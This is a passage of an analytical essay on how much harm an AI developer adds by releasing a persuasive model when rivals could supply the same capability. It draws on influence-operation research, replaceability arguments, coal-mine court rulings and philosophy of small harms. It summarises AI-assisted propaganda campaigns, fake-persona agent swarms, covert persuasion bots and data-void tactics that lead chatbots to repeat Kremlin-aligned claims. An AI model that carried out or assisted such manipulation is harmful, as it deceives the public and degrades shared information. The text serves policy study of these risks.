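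Propagandists had trouble getting attention before AI. China has long struggled to get foreigners to engage with its propaganda, while Russia has had more success abroad, partly by planting fake stories in legitimate media, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). AI removes one obstacle, the clumsy language that used to give foreign operators away. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe AI-driven operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but the researchers who revealed them still had to consider, on a Lawfare podcast, how to measure whether such operations work.

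This evidence has limits. A company can report only the operations it catches, and the most skilful ones may be the hardest to catch. It also has some interest in finding that the operations it hosted achieved little. Engagement is an imperfect measure too, because it leaves out people who read a post and move on, and includes replies from other fake accounts. But investigators outside the AI companies have reached similar conclusions, and it seems unlikely that a covert campaign would change many minds without anyone sharing or answering its posts.

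The Iranian and Russian cases also bear on whether a rival's model would do just as well. Olejnik had expected covert operators to avoid models on a company's servers, because the company can discover them and cut them off. Some operators used Claude anyway. They may have been careless or found Claude better or more convenient than the free alternatives. If they did prefer Claude, losing access would leave them with a worse or less convenient tool, even if they could carry on without it.

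### Changing what people talk about

The evidence so far suggests that most AI-assisted propaganda fails to persuade, but propagandists may have other aims. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, analyse influence operations by how they affect the prominence of ideas. On this view, an operation can succeed by getting people to discuss a subject, even if they don't believe the operation's claims.

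Linvill, Warren and their colleagues at Clemson University have since measured this for Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents news stories. Linvill and Warren explain the study in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The campaign places a story online and gets influencers to pass it to communities that would like it to be true. Real people then repeat it without knowing where it came from. The researchers followed 11 stories about the supposed corruption of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, over a year and a half. In one, he had bought a Bugatti sports car, and in another, his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery.

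Each story had its own vocabulary, which made it easy to track. For example, almost nobody on X had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the Cartier story appeared, and nobody could discuss that story without mentioning Cartier. The researchers could therefore compare the share of posts about Zelenskyy that contained a story's distinctive word before and after it appeared. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on average. Linvill says any marketing company would celebrate such a figure. He adds that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe.

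Eight percent is impressive for an invented story, but the figure includes posts that mock or debunk the story, which contain the same words as posts that spread it. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may have been the more successful ones. If the volume of posts was steady and each story faded after its week, 11 weeks at 8% is only about 1% of the conversation over a year and a half.

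The study is evidence against the idea that online conversation is too saturated for new manipulation to spread. Zelenskyy was already the subject of a huge number of posts, true and false, yet new fabrications kept gaining attention. Storm-1516 has also kept operating. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) reports that in September 2026 it was trying to undermine international confidence in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine, and notes that the operation has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence.

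None of this required a persuasive chatbot. The Russians spread the stories through influencers, much as advertisers do, so the campaign relied mainly on distribution. A better model could have helped produce the stories, and perhaps the documents and pictures that made them credible, but it would not by itself have provided the influencers.

#### Automated crowds

AI could help with distribution if it generated fake engagement in addition to messages. Fake likes and shares can create a false impression of support and crowd out genuine discussion, as DiResta and Josh Goldstein explain in *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School. Some researchers expect "swarms" of AI agents that pose as different people, coordinate with each other, and adjust their posts to get the most engagement. If these swarms worked, they would overcome the obstacles that have defeated most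 campaigns so far, because people tend to notice and trust what many others seem to be saying. However, the best-known paper on the subject, by Schroeder and colleagues, is a conceptual model without measurements, as Olejnik observes.

In his own experiment, Olejnik had four small models write 11,520 replies to threads from a Reddit debating forum as eight political characters, such as a sarcastic far-right one. Differences between the replies depended more on the character than on the model. When the models had to answer a counterargument, they kept closer to the character's ideology and became more extreme. This supports the claim that a campaign could replace one model with another. But one of the four models did all the scoring, and it mainly scored whether the replies suited the character. The experiment didn't measure whether human readers would care about the replies.

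In a secret experiment by University of Zurich researchers, automated accounts changed people's minds on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Members of that forum post their opinions in order to hear objections, and they pick out the replies that change their view. The accounts didn't have to win anyone's attention, so their success doesn't show that they would do as well elsewhere.

#### Answers that people ask for

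Propagandists also don't have to compete for a user's attention when the user brings a question to a chatbot. They can publish on topics that the mainstream press barely covers, so that a chatbot searching the web finds little except their pages. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 relevant answers.

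GDI picked topics on which it expected the models to be vulnerable, so the figure for ordinary questions must be far lower. The test also does not show that users believed the answers. But while a post that a model writes for a social media influence operation may never be read, in the situation GDI tested the developer's own product would deliver the claim to someone who had asked for information and had no reason to suspect propaganda.

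### Three explanations of the same evidence

If researchers add manipulation to what people already see and hardly anything changes, there are at least three possible explanations. The existing manipulation may have already done so much harm that more makes little difference. Manipulation may mostly fail, however much of it there is. Or the added manipulation may do harm that the researchers didn't measure.

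Experiments like Kalla's can't easily distinguish between the first two explanations. The participants who got the unmodified chatbot still encountered the usual rumours, fake accounts and misleading advertisements, so the comparison shows only what a little more manipulation does to people who already encounter plenty. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to remove most of the manipulation people already encounter.

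| Explanation | Total harm | What one more model adds | What would happen if platforms removed most manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is large and saturated | Large | Little, as long as supply stays high | The harm would fall substantially |
| Manipulation mostly fails | Small | Little | Hardly anything would change |
| Studies measure the wrong harm | Unknown, possibly large | Unknown | Opinions might stay the same while public debate or trust changed |

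X recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts, according to Jackson and Hendrix. Measuring opinions and topics of conversation before and after a takedown of that size could be informative. But if most of the supply remained, finding no change would still be compatible with saturation.

For political opinions, the second explanation currently fits best. AI texts got few replies, AI-assisted operations rarely found an audience, and stealth persuasion barely worked on people who could be persuaded in an open conversation. That last result is hard to reconcile with saturation. Attention may well be scarce, but there is little sign that manipulation has used up people's capacity to change their minds.

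Saturation is more plausible for some other harms, possibly including the loss of trust in online video. People who already assume that any clip could be fake have little trust left to lose. The Storm-1516 study supports the third explanation, which probably also applies to scams. Scam victims would not show up in a study of average political attitudes, and each one loses money regardless of how many others there are. The three explanations may therefore all be correct, each for a different harm.

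They have different consequences for a developer. If the harm is large and saturated, the third premise of the developer's argument holds and the release adds almost nothing. But the developer is still joining in something seriously harmful, and its defence depends entirely on the moral premise that harm which would happen anyway doesn't count. The defence also fails if supply falls far enough for additions to matter again, for instance because other companies introduce good safeguards.

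If manipulation mostly fails, a developer can argue that its model will do little harm, which is a better argument than saying the harm would happen anyway. This argument doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it would have applied to the first persuasive model too. However, it holds only if attention and trust remain hard to get, and AI companies are working to get more of both for their products. A model that people consult every day and confide in already has the attention and trust that most propaganda fails to get, so the failures of fake accounts on social media don't show that such a model is safe.

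If studies have measured the wrong harm, the developer can't yet say how much its release adds. A low score on a persuasion test doesn't show whether a model would help people invent stories, fake crowds or put propaganda in search results. The developer would have to test whether the model makes each of these easier than existing tools do, and the answers could differ. A campaign like Storm-1516, which already has stories and influencers, might gain almost nothing from another model. A campaign that can pay for a fake crowd but lacks the staff to run one might gain a great deal.

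## Calculating the harm that one release adds

A developer that has tested its model may know roughly how much manipulation the model makes possible. To work out how much harm the release adds, it also has to know how much manipulation there would be anyway and how much of its contribution others would replace. S is the total supply of manipulation after the release, and s is the part that comes from this developer's model. The replacement rate, r, is the share of s that others would supply if the developer held its model back. H(S) is the harm from a supply of S.

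If the developer withholds its model, supply falls by s, but others put back r times s, so the net fall is (1 − r)s. The marginal harm is then:

H(S) − H(S − (1 − r)s)

Nobody can fill in this formula with real measurements yet, but it is useful because it separates the two reasons why a release might add little harm: r may be close to 1, or the curve H may have flattened. A developer that relies on both reasons needs evidence for both.

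The formula also applies to safeguards. If identity checks would block the campaigns responsible for 7 of a model's 10 units of manipulation, then s is 7, and r is the share of those units that the campaigns would get elsewhere.

### Straight, flattening and stepped curves

Suppose that ten identical developers each supply 10 units of manipulation (a unit might be a million deceptive conversations), and that harm follows the curve H(S) = 100 × S/(S + 10), where S is the total supply. These numbers are illustrative. Harm rises steeply at first, then flattens as it approaches 100.

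| Developers in the market | Supply | Harm | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 83.3 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 90 | 90.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 90.9 | 0.9 |

If one of the ten withdraws and nobody replaces it, harm falls from 90.9 to 90.0, so its marginal harm is 0.91. With a replacement rate of 0.8, supply falls only to 98 and the marginal harm is 0.17.

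Each of the ten developers would get the same small answer from this calculation. Even without any replacement, their marginal harms add up to only 9.1, about a tenth of the harm they cause together. Each figure correctly measures the effect of one developer withdrawing while the other nine carry on. But if nine withdrew together, harm would fall by 40.9, five times the sum of their marginal harms. A government deciding whether to regulate the whole industry therefore shouldn't rely on the 0.91 figure, though it is the right one for a developer deciding alone.

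Other curves can give the same total harm and very different marginal harms.

| Response curve | Total harm | Marginal harm without replacement | Sum for all ten | Marginal harm if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 90.9 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 1.8 |
| Flattening | 90.9 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 0.17 |
| Step at 50 units | 90.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step at 95 units | 90.9 | 90.9 | 909 | 0 |

Scams probably come closest to the straight line. On a stepped curve, all the harm arrives at once when supply reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 50 units, no single withdrawal prevents any harm. If it is 95, any one of the ten could prevent all the harm by withdrawing, so the marginal harms add up to ten times the actual harm. Replacement also matters more near the threshold. If rivals replace 8 of the 10 withdrawn units, supply stays above 95 and the withdrawal prevents nothing.

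For a developer with a replacement rate of 0.8, the marginal harm is more than ten times as large on the straight line as on the flattening curve. There is little sign that manipulation has saturated political opinion, so a developer shouldn't assume the flattening curve just because it gives a lower estimate of harm.

### Better persuasion is not the same as more of it

So far the ten models have been equally persuasive. Now suppose one developer replaces its model with a more persuasive one, which raises the ceiling from 100 to 105 while supply stays at 100 units. Harm rises from 90.9 to 95.5. This increase of 4.5 is five times the harm the developer could have prevented by withdrawing its old model. A high replacement rate doesn't remove the increase, because rivals supplying the same number of units would do so with less persuasive models.

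On a flattening curve, extra messages mostly reach people who have already heard something similar. A more persuasive message can have a greater effect for the same amount of attention, or convince someone whom the existing messages would never have convinced. If a 5% improvement in persuasiveness only had the effect of a 5% increase in supply, improving all ten models would raise harm by just 0.4 units, because 105 units of supply cause 91.3 units of harm on the old curve.

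The figure of 4.5 still favors the critics of the release, because it assumes that one model raises the ceiling for the whole market. That might happen if most campaigns switched to the model or rivals quickly copied it. A model that keeps a tenth of the market would presumably raise harm by less, and it might not raise the ceiling at all if it deceived people whom others would have deceived anyway. Experiments also measure persuasion rather than harm, so the update that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive suggests that a ceiling could move between versions, but not by how much.

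If a developer has evidence that harm barely rises as the supply of online manipulation grows, it can cite that evidence for a model of average persuasiveness, but not for an unusually persuasive one, which may change how harm rises with supply.

### Dividing the total harm

Marginal harms usually don't add up to the total harm, so one might prefer a measure that assigns shares that do. The simplest divides the total equally. In the original example, dividing 90.9 among ten developers gives each a share of about 9.1.

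Another is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Here, a developer's Shapley value is the harm it adds on entering the market, averaged over every order in which the developers could enter one at a time. On the flattening curve, the first developer to enter adds 50, the second adds 16.7, and the last adds 0.9. Each developer takes each of the ten places equally often, so its average is again 9.1. The Shapley value always equals the equal share when contributors are identical.

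The two differ once one developer has a better model. Suppose the leader raises the ceiling to 105 whenever it is in the market, and nobody would replace any developer that left.

| Measure | The leader | Each of the nine rivals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal harm | 5.5 | 0.95 | 14.0 |
| Equal share | 9.5 | 9.5 | 95.5 |
| Shapley value | 13.1 | 9.2 | 95.5 |

The leader's marginal harm here is 5.5 rather than 4.5 because withdrawing removes its 10 units as well as its improvement. Its Shapley value is much higher because it averages the leader's marginal harm over every order of arrival, including those in which the leader arrives early, when the market is far from saturated.

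Neither an equal share nor a Shapley value measures how much harm would fall if a developer withdrew. In the original example, suppose a developer withheld a model with 5 units of benefit that nobody else would provide, to avoid the 9.1 units of harm attributed to it. Harm would fall by only 0.9 units, leaving the world 4.1 units worse off. Marginal harm is therefore the better measure of consequences when deciding whether to release. But if the ten developers had to pay for the damage, charging each for its marginal harm would raise only a tenth of the money, and the Shapley value would be a sensible way to divide the payment.

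The three measures agree when each addition increases the harm by the same amount and does not replace another source of harm. Glover's blackout is an example, because every heater prolongs it by about the same amount.

### What sets the replacement rate

Much of the philosophical work on replacement is about careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned down the job, someone slightly less efficient would have taken it and saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week.

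MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. An engineer at a petrochemical company may cause no more emissions than the person who would otherwise have had her job, and if she gives much of her salary to charity, some people are better off and nobody is worse off. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill declines to extend the argument to philanthropy by hit men or child traffickers.

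A safety-minded AI company could compare itself to Schindler, whose factories did less harm than they would have done under someone else. A less careful company might otherwise take its place in the market. For the comparison to hold, the company would have to show that its model does less harm than a replacement would. Strict safeguards aren't sufficient evidence, because a blocked campaign may move to a careless rival. In that case, the safeguards have reduced harm only to the extent that the rival's model is less effective, more expensive or less convenient.

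MacAskill also points out that replacement can change who gets hurt. A speculator may trade in different commodities from the person who would have replaced her, and so hurt people her replacement would not have. Similarly, if a scammer loses access to a model and another with different targets takes his place, the total harm H may stay the same, even though the people the first would have cheated keep their savings.

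The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours once used replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the job anyway, as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It backed away from this view and apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It noted that an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that the person it would have hired instead is often noticeably worse. It also warned against treating partial replacement as complete, because even half of a large harm is large.

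The persuasion experiments allow a rough guess at the replacement rate, r, for one model. A campaign that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5 would have kept about 83% of the persuasive effect. If nine in ten campaigns switched, r would be about 0.75. Better prompts could raise it, and refusals by GPT-5 could lower it a lot.

#### Chains of replacement

Comparing a worker only with her immediate replacement can give a wrong estimate of the difference she makes. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this comparison the Simple Analysis and objects that it leaves out a chain of further replacements. The person who takes the job leaves another job open, someone else fills that one, and so on. The decision's total effect is the sum of the effects along the whole chain.

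AI companies can set off similar chains. If a campaign moves to a rival that is short of computing capacity, it may outbid another customer, who then goes to a third company or gives up. A release can start a chain in the opposite direction. If a new model draws campaigns away from a rival, and the rival cuts its prices because it has idle capacity, other campaigns that couldn't afford the rival's model may start using it. Total supply then grows, even though the first campaigns only swapped one model for another.

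#### Delay

The replacement rate also changes over time. Suppose a developer withholds its model, and an equally good rival model appears six months later. Over two years, others would supply the capability for 18 of the 24 months, so the average replacement rate would be 0.75. But the rate is 0 for the first six months and 1 afterwards. If an election takes place in the third month, the developer can't use the rival model's later release to excuse its own contribution to the harm.

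Delaying a release does less good when the harm is continuous and nobody uses the extra time. If scammers would start six months later and carry on indefinitely, withholding the model protects people only for those six months. The delay may do more good if platforms or banks use it to improve their defences.

#### Releases that change what rivals do

The calculation so far treats rivals' plans as fixed, but a release may prompt rivals to release their own models sooner or to relax safeguards that drive customers away. Glover calls such self-reinforcing effects spirals. Pomona College gives the example of a political party that loses support, which makes voting for it seem pointless, so it loses more. One vote may then matter even if the party has no chance of winning this time.

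In the worked example, suppose a release of 10 units leads rivals to add 2 units they wouldn't otherwise have supplied, those 2 lead to another 0.4, and so on, until supply has risen by 12.5 units. Withholding the model would prevent the whole increase, so the replacement rate is negative (−0.25), and the marginal harm is 1.17 instead of 0.91. On the straight line, it would be 11.4 instead of 9.1.

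The replacement rate can also be above 1. If a company with good monitoring closed its service, campaigns might move to open-weight models that nobody monitors and produce more manipulation than before. A developer that believes this has an argument for releasing a model with safeguards, but not for releasing one without them, because its own service would then be unmonitored too.

### When courts hear that someone else will supply it

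Mining companies have made a version of the developer's argument in court for years. They say a new coal mine won't add to emissions because, without it, customers would burn coal from another mine. Lawyers call this market substitution. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources Case* gives another name for it, the "Drug Dealers Defence", and lists a series of cases from 2007 onwards in which Australian courts and the national government accepted it. Several later courts have been more sceptical.

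In 2017, a US federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, reviewed the Bureau of Land Management's approval of coal mine leases in Wyoming. The bureau had assumed that if it refused the leases, other mines would replace all of the coal, some 230 million tons a year. The judges found nothing in the bureau's records to support this assumption. They also called it irrational, because removing that much coal from the market would raise its price, and people burn less coal when it costs more. A government forecast that the bureau relied on included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more by 2030 and Americans used 16% less of it.

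For a small supplier in a competitive market, the replacement rate is r = e/(e + d), where e is the percentage by which other suppliers expand when the price rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut back. If e is 4 and d is 1, r is 0.8. It reaches 1 only if buyers ignore the price or the other suppliers can expand without a price rise.

Other models would replace a withheld language model more completely than other coal replaces coal left unmined. An AI company with spare computing capacity can serve another customer at the same price, and an open-weight model is free to download. But a covert campaign that switches models also needs people who can set up the new one, and it may get worse results or run a higher risk of discovery. Some campaigns will do less because of these difficulties.

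#### How much replacement is enough

An English judge, Mr Justice Holgate, looked at the numbers more closely when he quashed the approval of a coal mine at Whitehaven (*FoE and South Lakeland*, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2024). The mining company argued that its coal would displace American coal in European steelworks, leaving an equal amount in the ground in the United States. An expert witness, Michael Grubb, had calculated that the mine would increase global emissions unless about 99% of its coal displaced American coal. Using the company's own figures, which gave it credit for running a cleaner mine, the threshold was still 91.5%.

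The minister who approved the mine had found only that "a significant degree of substitution" was likely. Yet he concluded that the effect on emissions would be broadly neutral, which Holgate found impossible to reconcile with partial substitution. According to the campaigners, burning the coal would release 194 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. Even with a replacement rate of 0.8, the mine would have added about 39 million tonnes. A developer makes the same mistake as the minister if it shows that campaigns have good alternatives and concludes that its release adds nothing.

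Another problem for the company was that American coal no longer wanted by European steelworks might go to Asia, where the company's own consultants expected demand for this type of American coal to grow. The campaigners pointed out that the company contradicted itself by saying that it could sell its own coal in Asia if European demand dried up, but that American mines would leave their displaced coal in the ground instead of selling it there. An AI company would similarly contradict itself if it told investors that demand for persuasive models was growing fast, but told regulators that any rival it displaced would find no other customers.

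Holgate held that if the company wanted credit for coal that would stay in the ground, the company, not the public, had to produce the evidence. He also required it to assess the emissions from burning the new coal separately from the emissions saved by displacing other coal. Otherwise, he said, the argument "proves too much", since a company that declared the two equal would never have to measure either. By the same standard, an AI developer would publish separate estimates of the harm that people will do with its model and of how much of that harm rivals would otherwise have enabled, with evidence for each.

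#### Whether others would follow a refusal

The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) refused permission for a coal mine at Rocky Hill in Australia. The company had warned that mining might move to countries with weaker rules, such as India or Indonesia, and that emissions might even rise. The judge found no evidence that this would happen and thought that other countries might follow Australia in refusing new mines. In the Whitehaven case, campaigners similarly argued that approval would undermine Britain's efforts to persuade other countries to give up coal, and Holgate held that the minister had to explain how he had dealt with this argument.

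If a refusal makes other refusals more likely, it lowers the replacement rate. This effect is probably strongest for a country or leading company that others watch, but it is easy to exaggerate. Rivals might respond to a leading AI company's restraint by following its example or by rushing to take its customers, and we can't tell from the court cases which is more likely.

The Australian judge also objected on moral grounds that unacceptable damage from one project doesn't become acceptable because some other, hypothetical project might do the same damage. This objection contradicts the developer's fourth premise, that harm which would happen anyway doesn't count. It doesn't depend on the replacement rate, so better market data wouldn't answer it.

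#### The Shell case

In the Netherlands, the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. A lower court had ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. The appeal court agreed that Shell has an obligation to counter dangerous climate change, but held that a civil court couldn't set a percentage. According to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024), it also considered an order covering the emissions of Shell's customers ineffective, because other companies could take over Shell's buying and reselling of oil and gas. The judges accepted that any reduction in emissions helps the climate, but not that a duty on Shell alone would produce a reduction, as Dutch News' *Shell wins appeal in landmark greenhouse gas climate case* (2024) reports.

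This ruling may not be final. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, substitution was decisive for Shell but irrelevant in the earlier Urgenda case against the Dutch state, and the court did not explain how the difference between a company and a state led to different outcomes. The Dutch Supreme Court heard the Shell case in May 2026 (AFP, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026), and the claimants expect a ruling in the first half of 2027 (Milieudefensie, *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*).

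Shell's oil trading is easier to replace than a mine's output. If Shell stops reselling oil that others have pumped, another trader can sell it, but if a mine never opens, its coal stays in the ground. An AI company that only rents out access to someone else's open-weight model is like the trader, because its customers can get the same model elsewhere if it closes. A company that trains a more persuasive model than anyone else's is more like the mine, because the model won't exist until someone builds it.

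None of these courts measured a replacement rate. The American and English judges found only that officials had assumed too much replacement on too little evidence, not that other suppliers would stay out of the market. The American ruling didn't cancel the leases, but the Bureau of Land Management had to redo its analysis, as its *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018) explains. The rulings are therefore a better guide to what a developer should have to prove than to how replaceable its model is.

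### The same discount for benefits

Some of a model's benefits would also happen without it. 80,000 Hours warns against excusing a harmful job because someone else would take it, and against dismissing a useful job for the same reason. A developer that discounts a model's harm but counts its benefits in full is making the first mistake, which favors release.

Discounting only the harm can make a harmful release look beneficial. Suppose people use a model to do 20 units of harm and 10 units of good, both grow linearly with supply, and the replacement rate is 0.8 for both. The release then adds 4 units of harm and 2 of good, a net loss of 2. A developer that discounts only the harm will compare 4 units of harm with 10 of good and conclude that the release does a net 6 units of good. Applying the same rate to both makes the balance smaller but never changes its sign.

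The replacement rates for harm and good may well differ, though. Honest users can switch to almost any rival, while liars may be refused, as they would be by GPT-5.2. If most rivals had good safeguards, the benefits of a new model with weak safeguards would be easier to replace than its harms. Suppose its users do 20 units of good with a replacement rate of 0.9, and 10 units of harm with a replacement rate of 0.5. The model appears to do twice as much good as harm, but its release adds only 2 units of good and 5 of harm.

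Benefits can saturate as well. A voter who already has several chatbots that can explain a tax proposal gains little from one more.

The Rocky Hill judgment has the opposite imbalance. The NSW Land and Environment Court found that the mine wasn't necessary for making steel, because other Australian mines could supply the coal. Yet it counted the mine's emissions as a reason for refusal without subtracting the similar emissions those mines would presumably cause if they dug up more coal to meet the demand. The court also refused permission because it considered the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community unacceptable by themselves. A mine elsewhere wouldn't have done that damage to the same valley. But a court that discounts the value of a mine's coal because others can supply it should be willing to consider the same discount for the emissions.

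A developer might reply that it spends its revenue on things rivals would not, such as safety research. This resembles MacAskill's view that someone else would have done the petrochemical engineer's work but would not have made the same donations. If the developer is right, it can count the additional research almost in full, but not any research that a rival with the same revenue would also have funded.

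Even a correct calculation that slightly favours release may not be enough to justify it. As MacAskill notes, people generally think it is more wrong to cause a harm than it is right to bring about a benefit of the same size. His example is a bombing raid that would save 101 civilians but kill 100 others as a side effect. Carrying out the raid doesn't seem right, even though it would save one life on balance.

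## Threshold accounts: harm that arrives in steps

Many people think that contributing to a shared harm matters morally only if the contribution pushes the total past a threshold, a level at which the harm jumps. On this view, a developer does wrong by releasing its model if the release pushes the supply of manipulation past such a threshold. If the supply stays below the threshold, or had already passed it, the model's contribution to the harm does not make the release wrong.

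The account works best when the threshold is sharp, as in Glover's election example, which has what he calls an absolute threshold. His blackout example has only a discrimination threshold, the point below which a difference is too small for anyone to notice or measure. Pollution is usually like the blackout, according to Pomona College. If no single addition is big enough to notice, it may seem that none crosses a threshold, and the account would then excuse everyone.

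### Bandits and torturers

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells a story that Glover invented to show why he thought this excuse was absurd. A hundred bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit eats one person's meal. The bandits return a week later, now with moral qualms. They realize that each lunch consists of 100 baked beans, and that the pleasure of a single bean is too small to notice. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone.

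Glover concludes that unnoticeable harms count as fractions of noticeable ones, which he calls the principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts to cause a detectable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. In the second raid, each bandit takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people, which adds up to one lunch, the same amount he took in the first. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, finds the argument for the principle rather weak, because Glover only points out how unpalatable it would be to reject it.

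The principle applies only to harms that come in degrees, and this restriction matters. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers five people who together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person would seem to be right to stay and help, even though someone they could have saved elsewhere dies.

Online manipulation can seriously harm one person or very slightly harm many. We can object to a scammer emptying a pensioner's bank account without a theory of tiny harms. Other campaigns leave a million readers very slightly worse informed. By Glover's principle, if a thousand such campaigns together leave the readers noticeably worse informed, each has done a thousandth of the damage.

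The philosopher Derek Parfit made the problem harder with a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as they did under the old method.

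He believes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. How bad a pain is depends on how much the sufferer minds it, and people can be slightly mistaken about that. Suppose instead that an unnoticeable change never makes pain worse. Then the pain after one turn is no worse than before, the pain after two turns is no worse than after one, and so on, so after a thousand turns the victim would be no worse off than at the start. Anyone who accepts the assumption but rejects this conclusion would have to deny that "no worse than" carries over from each step to the next.

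Even if tiny harms are real, many of them together may not be as bad as one large harm. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, asks whether it is really no worse for a torturer to turn one victim's dial from zero to 1,000 than to turn a thousand victims' dials from zero to one. Similarly, leaving a thousand people each a little more confused about tariffs may not be as bad as causing one pensioner to lose her savings.

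### Whether some addition must make a difference

Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right or wrong. He accepts that the torturers would be a serious problem for this view if each of them made no difference to how the victims feel. But he argues that such a case is impossible.

Imagine a victim connected to a thousand switches. He says he isn't in pain when they are all off, and says he is when they are all on. If no switch ever changed how he felt, flipping one more could never change his answer, and he would still say he wasn't in pain after the thousandth. His answer does change, so at least one switch must make a difference to how he feels.

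The difference may be very small. A victim who reported mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred might now report it eleven times. He might also be unable to tell settings 66 and 67 apart when he compares them directly, even though 67 feels slightly different from no current and 66 doesn't.

Kagan concludes that every collective harm of this kind has at least one trigger, an addition that makes things worse. People usually don't know which additions are triggers, so each person risks making one, and he condemns their acts because of this risk.

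Nefsky replied in 2011, and Spiekermann agrees, that a change in the victim's answer doesn't prove that two neighbouring settings feel different. The victim could truthfully say at every setting that it feels the same as the one before, yet at some point switch from "no" to "yes" when asked whether he is in pain. Similarly, in a long row of shades from green to orange, each shade may look identical to its neighbours even though the two ends look nothing alike.

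Nefsky also doubts that there is always a definite trigger. Kagan describes a fishing village where the fish population will crash if enough people each take one fish too many. Nefsky answers that there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't, and so no particular fish that makes the difference. In another of her examples, someone raises the current in a machine by tiny amounts, and the machine registers only whole kilovolts. The reading could change at any moment when it is close to one kilovolt, and exactly when it does probably depends on mechanical or environmental factors, not on the last tiny increase.

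Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, responds that the word "healthy" is vague but the lake's condition is not. Near the boundary, each fish or few fish removed leaves the population slightly less able to recover, regardless of where people draw the line for "healthy". In the machine case, given the exact conditions when the reading changed, there was some lowest setting at which it would have changed. The increase that reached that setting therefore made the difference, though it may not have been the last one.

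Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, defends Kagan's conclusion without relying on the victim's answers. One pain can be slightly worse than another even if the victim can't tell them apart, just as two baths can differ in temperature by less than a thermometer registers. If every setting were as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first, which it isn't. So at least one setting must be worse than the one before, even if the victim can't say which.

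That still leaves the question open for anyone who thinks only noticeable differences matter. Gunnemyr (2024) argues in *Making a vague difference* that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case, but that crossing it need not be noticeable.

#### A lottery over the settings

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids much of this dispute. He starts by assuming that raising the machine by one level never makes the victim worse off, and that an act is permissible if it affects only this victim and is guaranteed not to make him worse off.

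Now suppose a fair lottery will decide the victim's level, with one ticket for each level from 0 to 999. Someone proposes to raise the number on every ticket by one. Whichever ticket is drawn, the victim will get just one level more than he would have, so by the two assumptions the change is permissible. But the tickets would then run from 1 to 1,000. The change replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible discomfort, and leaves his chances of every other level the same. The new lottery is plainly worse for him, and it would be wrong to impose it.

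At least one assumption must therefore be false. If the first is false, some unnoticeable additions do harm. If the second is false, an act can be wrong even when it is guaranteed to make nobody worse off. Either way, a developer can't excuse its release just by saying that each person it affects will notice no difference. It would have to show that its addition is harmless and that harmlessness is enough to make the release permissible.

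#### Where each side is strongest

Nefsky's is the most serious objection to Kagan's proof, because a change in what people report isn't the same as a change between two neighbouring feelings. The objection is strongest when the harm consists entirely in how something feels, and weaker when the outcome depends on something people count, such as votes or money.

Most of the harms from manipulation are closer to Kagan's examples. A woman who stays at home on election day because of a false report of violence loses her vote whether or not she ever learns the report was false. In the persuasion experiments, people were poor at telling when their partner was lying to them, so their failure to notice manipulation is poor evidence that it did them no harm. Parfit makes the related point that a radiation victim notices her cancer even if she never learns what caused it.

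### When the threshold has already been passed

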